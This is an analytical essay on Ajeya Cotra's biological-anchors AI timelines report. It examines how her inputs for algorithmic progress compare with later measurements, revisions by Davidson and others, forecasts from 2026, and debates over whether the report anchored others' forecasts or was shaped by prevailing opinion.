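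The measured rate of 3.0 is uncertain. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post that appears to be Crox's report card, Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. The post puts total growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the model it was updating. Both comparisons show a large error in the same direction.

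Cotra had flagged the rate of algorithmic progress as her least researched input, but her spreadsheet treated it as a set of fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought this made her model overconfident. A wide probability distribution for this rate would have given more weight to early dates. When she spoke to Filan, she did test the model with no algorithmic progress, but actual progress turned out to be faster than she had assumed.

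### Was it one wrong number?

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present ones. But her model sets both how fast algorithms improve and how far they can improve. In the medium-horizon example, the compute requirement starts at 3e34 FLOP and algorithms can reduce it at most a thousandfold, so faster algorithmic progress alone could not bring it below 3e31 FLOP.

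| Algorithmic gain per year | Limit on total gain | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41-fold | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| 3-fold | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| 1.41-fold | none | 2042 |
| 3-fold | none | 2032 |

At threefold a year, algorithms reach the limit in 2026. From then on only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets can close the gap, and they still take until 2043. Removing the limit without changing the speed saves about a year. With both changes, the date is the solution of:

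3e34 ÷ 3^(*t* − 2020) = 1e26 × 2^((*t* − 2020)/2.5) × 2^((*t* − 2025)/2)

This gives *t* ≈ 2032.3, by which time algorithms have reduced the requirement about 770,000-fold. The date for the short-horizon anchor, which has a 100-fold limit, similarly moves from 2035 to 2033 with the faster rate alone, and to 2027 without the limit.

The measured rate gives some reason to drop the limits. Six years at that rate would already give a 730-fold gain, and the short-horizon anchor's limit would have been passed by 2024. But the rate was measured on existing kinds of model, while Cotra's limits apply to a transformative model, on which nobody can yet measure progress. If physical computation also grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025, the medium-horizon date becomes 2030. At the example's hardware prices, the training run would then cost about $210 billion.

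The successor model in Alexander's comparison comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, assumed that AI would speed up AI research before it could do everything a person can. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Between those two points, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. Each doubling of research effort on algorithms doubles their efficiency 1.25 times, so effort that grows 2.4-fold a year makes them about three times as efficient each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

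Davidson expected AI to go from automating 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. His changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thought in early 2026 that feedback from automation had barely begun, so it explains little of Cotra's error up to then.

Alexander says that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030, but *Takeoff speeds update* also relies on a lower training requirement for AGI. The original model reaches full automation of the economy around 2040. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moves this to late 2034, and lowering the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP moves it further, to late 2028. The post's overall estimate, across a range of assumptions, is about 2030.

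The lower requirement rests on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If systems trained with about 1e27 effective FLOP can already automate 2.5% of tasks, full automation must be closer than he had assumed. According to the post, the guess is hard to ground in data, and a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the results substantially.

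So the revised date of 2030 depends on more than one corrected number. The computation that TAI requires, the most uncertain of Cotra's original inputs, remains untested. Alexander thinks measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rule out her short-horizon anchor. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it, and the best models had moved from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours without becoming AGI.

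But METR's "time horizon" is the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon is the wait for a useful training signal, which can be much shorter. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do hours-long programming tasks, which is, if anything, evidence that training on short horizons can teach models to do long tasks. Cotra expected something like this in 2020, when she thought models trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service and routine coding.

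### Forecasts in 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, made another forecast in January 2026 that soon looked too cautious. The best model could then complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours. She expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. She now guessed that the task length would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

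Her January forecast assumed that the time horizon would double twice a year, a rule of thumb based on the trend since 2019. During 2025 it had doubled every three and a half months, and at that rate it would reach 54 hours by the end of 2026. As with algorithmic progress in 2020, she had used a slower rate than recent data suggested.

She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. She meant that a developer could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by only 25%. She thought full automation was much more likely over the next three to five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule it out sooner.

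The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly updates its forecasts for several AI milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of them, the Automated Coder, as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than do without it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for a stronger milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier. The next update changed these forecasts little.

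| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | TAI, able to speed up economic growth tenfold | median about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | TAI, with automated AI research as a sufficient route | median about 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | median about 2043 |
| *Takeoff speeds update*, 2025 | AI able to do practically all economic tasks | about 2030 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | fully automated AI research | 10% during 2026 |
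| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated Coder | medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |

The difference between 2028 and 2050 does not measure Cotra's error. Automating programming, or even AI research, is a weaker milestone than TAI as she defined it in 2020, and forecasters disagree about how quickly one leads to the other. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is closer to her definition and might well exceed it.

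### Yudkowsky's record

If TAI arrives anywhere near these dates, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but he gave no median, so we can't tell how close he was. His reasoning has a more mixed record. He expected researchers to find a better method before anyone could afford Cotra's training runs, but most progress since 2020 has come from scaling up deep learning and making it more efficient. Astral Codex Ten still gives him credit for arguing that TAI would come early either because deep learning paid off quickly or because something replaced it.

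*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, goes further and counts test-time compute, which lets a model use more computation on each answer, as the kind of new method Yudkowsky meant. It helps explain how GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with probably less than ten times the training computation, when earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter answered that extra computation per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long. Test-time compute gives Yudkowsky's warning some support, because Cotra's model counts only training and so misses this source of progress. But the method still builds on large trained models.

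Alexander defends Cotra's method as useful because better inputs give a date close to current forecasts. The reply compares the method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This cancelling no longer protects the answer when one guess could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, as Cotra's estimate of the training requirement could.

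It is also easy to choose better inputs after seeing what happened. Kokotajlo's experience is better evidence for the method, because he recalls that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed its inputs to ones he believed and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure.

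## Did the report pull other people's forecasts towards 2050?

In 2022 a commenter on Cotra's update was puzzled that Cotra, researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and users of the forecasting site Metaculus usually had similar median years, even though they argued about timelines in very different ways. The commenter found all the arguments inconclusive and thought they could easily all be wrong.

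Anchoring on Cotra's number would explain the pattern, but so would three other things.

| Explanation | How it makes forecasts similar | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | People see 2050 first and adjust too little | The number moves people even when they have no reason to trust its source |
| Deference | People adopt Cotra's estimate because they trust her | They name her as their source and move when she moves |
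| Shared evidence | Everyone watches the same AI systems and trends | Forecasts move together after major events, even among people who never read the report |
| Conformity | Prevailing opinion influenced Cotra's choice of inputs | Similar dates were common before the report, and she adjusted inputs to match them |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022 was a chance to tell the first two apart, because people who deferred to her should have moved with her, while people anchored on her old number should have lagged behind. Nobody seems to have collected enough forecasts from before and after that date to check.

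### Whom people said they trusted

In October 2022 Sam Clarke posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted a timeline had worked one out themselves, and that most of the community's beliefs about timelines came from perhaps ten people. When someone repeats another person's forecast, such as "median 2040", without naming the source, listeners mistake it for an independent estimate. They then count the same opinion several times and become too confident.

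One commenter on the post described a rule that shows how large this effect could be: independent judgements can be combined by multiplying their odds. If you give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance (odds of 1) and a friend gives it 60% (odds of 1.5), your new estimate should be 60%. If three friends each say 60%, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4, or 77%. But if all three got their figure from Cotra, they count as one opinion, and your estimate should be only 60%.

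The commenter also proposed an experiment in which people would give a probability, see somebody else's and then give their own again. The researchers would then compare the change with the rule. One group could see an expert's probability, another a layperson's, and a third a number from a wheel of fortune, as in Tversky and Kahneman's study. The third group would separate anchoring from deference, because people have no reason to defer to a random number. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI timelines.

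In a simpler survey, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong told Clarke whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Clarke reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third barely changed the results. Clarke also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report together because their views depended on similar assumptions.

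This is good evidence that many active forum users trusted Cotra, but it doesn't show how far she moved their forecasts. Anyone could take the survey, and Clarke doubted that the sample represented even the forums' users. A commenter noted that Epoch AI had given less weight to Cotra and more to Metaculus than these respondents did. The survey also recorded only a ranking, which doesn't distinguish people who copied Cotra's forecast from people who gave it slightly more weight than anyone else's. Her median was already 2040 by October, so people who deferred to her then had no reason to say 2050.

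The number of people who named themselves is probably too high. One reader of the results thought they might have claimed an independent view because they were eager to have one. They wrote that Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five or seven years had in fact "trickled down" to them, although they would give both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. This is the closest thing to direct testimony of anchoring, because deferring means giving a forecast the weight you think it deserves, and this reader was giving these forecasts more. But it is only one person's account, and the two forecasts are more than a decade apart.

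Another commenter described how people can defer to others without noticing. Someone says AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason, and the listener thinks the reason persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker. Some forecasters try to avoid spreading their views this way. A footnote in *Broad timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer usually states odds close to their own independent view "to avoid deference cascades".

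### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025) made a more serious accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had held badly mistaken views about AI, that these views had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example on timelines was Cotra's report, and his main example on danger was a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that both reports were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views.

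He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding, or had the organisation's reputation behind them, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tolerance of dissent among the staff would not count, and neither would public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week.

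Several people with first-hand knowledge replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, including one who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded. This commenter agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a reasonable summary of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020, and that some communities had deferred to it a lot. They thought these communities deferred more because its staff had a reputation for thinking well than because of its money, and added that rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons. They also remembered asking someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the organisation didn't want its grantees to change their beliefs to match its own.

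The same commenter and another said that the median had mattered little to funding. Open Philanthropy acted on the possibility of early AI, they said, because people could influence that future more easily, which made work that would help in it seem more valuable. The second commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%, and cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as an example.

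Karnofsky also replied. His published figures from 2021, including a 50% chance of TAI by 2060, broadly matched what he had already believed for several years. He now put the chance of TAI by about 2031 above 50%. But he argued that people can make good decisions with a mediocre forecast. While he oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work, from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what it should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made its grants worse, because many of those people wanted less work on policy.

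Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said that when funders think AI is probably distant and pay for papers just in case, the papers tend to do harm. He also said that grantees learn what their funders like to hear. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, remembered the reports as earnest attempts to work something out in public. Yudkowsky accepted that they were earnest but complained that Open Philanthropy had not realised how hard it is to keep beliefs about timelines free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

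The replies seriously weaken the claim that a 2050 median decided the grants. Since 2016, four years before Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy had publicly based its priorities on the chance of AI by 2036. But most of this evidence is people's memories of their own or their colleagues' work, and nobody in the exchange went through the grants to show how much money depended on short timelines. Outsiders did expect the report to matter; in 2022 Astral Codex Ten described it as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

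Yudkowsky's point about publicity holds up better. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 where two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others AI was worth building without convincing them it was dangerous. If people with short timelines often kept quiet, a newcomer looking for a forecast would mostly have found longer ones. Open Philanthropy's other early report on timelines, which extrapolated from how long researchers had already been trying, was even more conservative. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* gives that report's probabilities as 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

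Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates, came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who helped build it said that its basic version existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared. That account weighs against reading the timing as a sign that Open Philanthropy had waited until short timelines were respectable.

### Forecasts from before and after the report

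Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the charge as it applied to Oxford. In 2017 he had asked eight well-known staff there to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, remembered a few leading safety researchers arguing in 2017 for timelines of only five years. He had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

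These forecasts show that, three years before the report, respected people in the community expected AGI well before 2050. To find out whether the report pushed their forecasts later, Ord would have had to repeat the exercise with the same eight people in 2021. No such before-and-after series seems to exist for any part of the community, only forecasts from separate groups that were asked about different things.

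*Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* describes 14 LessWrong users who posted their forecasts in 2020. By 1 September, shortly before Cotra released her drafts, their combined forecast, which gave more weight to answers that readers had voted for, had a median of June 2047. The forum's *2022 Survey Results* gives a median of 2043 for the "singularity", a loosely defined point at which technology transforms the world. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

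| When | Who | Forecast of | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | machines better at every task | 2061 |
| 2017 | 8 staff of the Future of Humanity Institute | AGI | 2034 |
| August 2020 | 14 LessWrong users | AGI | 2047 |
| September 2020 | Cotra | TAI | about 2050 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | machines better at every task | 2059 |
| 2022 | 132 LessWrong users | singularity | 2043 |

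These figures show no jump towards 2050, but they could easily miss one. If the median forecast among LessWrong users was already 2047, Cotra's number would hardly have moved it. It would have narrowed the spread, by making early forecasts later and late forecasts earlier. Half of the answers in 2022 lay between 2035 and 2060, but nobody had asked the same people two years before, so we can't tell whether the spread narrowed. LessWrong's surveys can't show this either, because the number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020 and was still only 186 in 2022.

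Differing definitions also make the report's influence harder to judge. Matthew Barnett told Yudkowsky in December 2025 that his median for TAI, as Cotra had defined it, was still around 2045. Someone who read that as an AGI forecast could attribute the date to her report's influence, but it partly reflects how much economic growth her definition requires.

The effect of shared evidence is easier to see in the later data. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, found that the researchers' forecast changed by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, then moved much earlier in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Karnofsky and many others in Cotra's circle also give much earlier dates now than they did before ChatGPT. Forecasters can react to the same products without reading each other's reports, though ChatGPT can't explain why Cotra changed her forecast three months before its release.

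### Forecasters who ended up elsewhere

Kokotajlo adopted Cotra's model but not her date. He thought everyone's timeline should be a variation on it, but his own inputs gave about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that Kokotajlo's intuition had come first, and Kokotajlo agreed that intuitions played a central part.

In the 2020 LessWrong thread, an August answer that appears to be Kokotajlo's has a median of about 2035, and a follow-up a year later moves it to 2030. If the answer is his, then when Cotra posted her drafts he expected AGI long before 2050, and her spreadsheet can explain only a small part of their disagreement. That supports Yudkowsky's suspicion about where the date came from. It is also evidence against anchoring, at least in this case, because Kokotajlo studied the report closely and moved further from its number.

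The largest group to differ from Cotra gave answers that implied a later date than hers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks, which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that when the organisers put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, leaving her training requirement unchanged, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090.

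Much of the difference came from spending forecasts. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024 and only $300 million by 2050, while Cotra had projected $1 billion by 2025. The superforecasters' 2024 figure was already wrong when the organisers published the comparison in 2023. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas Cotra's model produced about 35% from the superforecasters' own inputs.

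Yudkowsky had suggested that forecasters hired with Open Philanthropy's money might tell it what it wanted to hear. A commenter answered that the superforecasters should then have been much closer to Cotra. Yudkowsky then proposed that Open Philanthropy welcomed disagreement only from people who thought AI was further away or less dangerous, and said all the money in its 2023 essay contest had gone to such critics. When it announced the winners, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of the tournament. But the forecasts came first, so the prize could have affected them only if the forecasters had guessed what Open Philanthropy would reward. Yudkowsky conceded that they might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

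The tournament shows that skilled forecasters did not all drift towards 2050. It is weaker evidence about people who heard Cotra's date from friends and colleagues every week.

### Whether opinion shaped the report

In 2022 Cotra described several pressures on her own forecast. One was "sluggish updating incentives": the more she changed her mind, the less reasonable her earlier forecast would look, so she had a motive to move slowly in case that forecast turned out to be right. On the other hand, most of her friends felt strongly that AI was coming soon, a belief that helped to justify their choice of career. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too short. She also spent far more time imagining worlds where AI moved fast than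 ones where it moved slowly.

These pressures pull in opposite directions, and she didn't know how to correct for them. She thought her updated forecast might be close to the median among the people she spent most time with, or might still be later than theirs. If her 2050 forecast had anchored those people, they would not have been pressing her towards an earlier date.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective suspected that social pressure had affected the original report as well. They thought that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked respectable again, though they didn't accuse her of doing this deliberately. Their evidence was that she and Carlsmith had both later moved in the same direction as opinion around them, and that Cotra attributed her change more to thinking and conversation than to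 events.

Cotra had room to assume faster algorithmic progress than she did. A reply, apparently from Scott Alexander, said she had little freedom there because only one study of it existed, but her report also mentions a 2013 study of six fields. Christiano thought that study was consistent with the required computation halving every 13 to 36 months, and Cotra chose 24 to 42 months. She had even more freedom in choosing the horizon lengths and the weights on the anchors, and the medians of her own conservative and aggressive versions are 50 years apart. The first commenter added that her 2022 update found about five ways to reach an earlier date without assuming faster algorithmic progress.

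Cotra could have steered the model towards an acceptable date, but none of this shows that she did. The suspicion is also hard to test, as the commenter admitted, partly because it is unclear whose opinion she would have been matching. The forecast was about 2060 among AI researchers, 2047 in the LessWrong thread and 2034 among the staff in Oxford, so almost any date in that range would have agreed with somebody. Dated versions of her spreadsheet would be better evidence, since they could show whether she changed the inputs after seeing the median.
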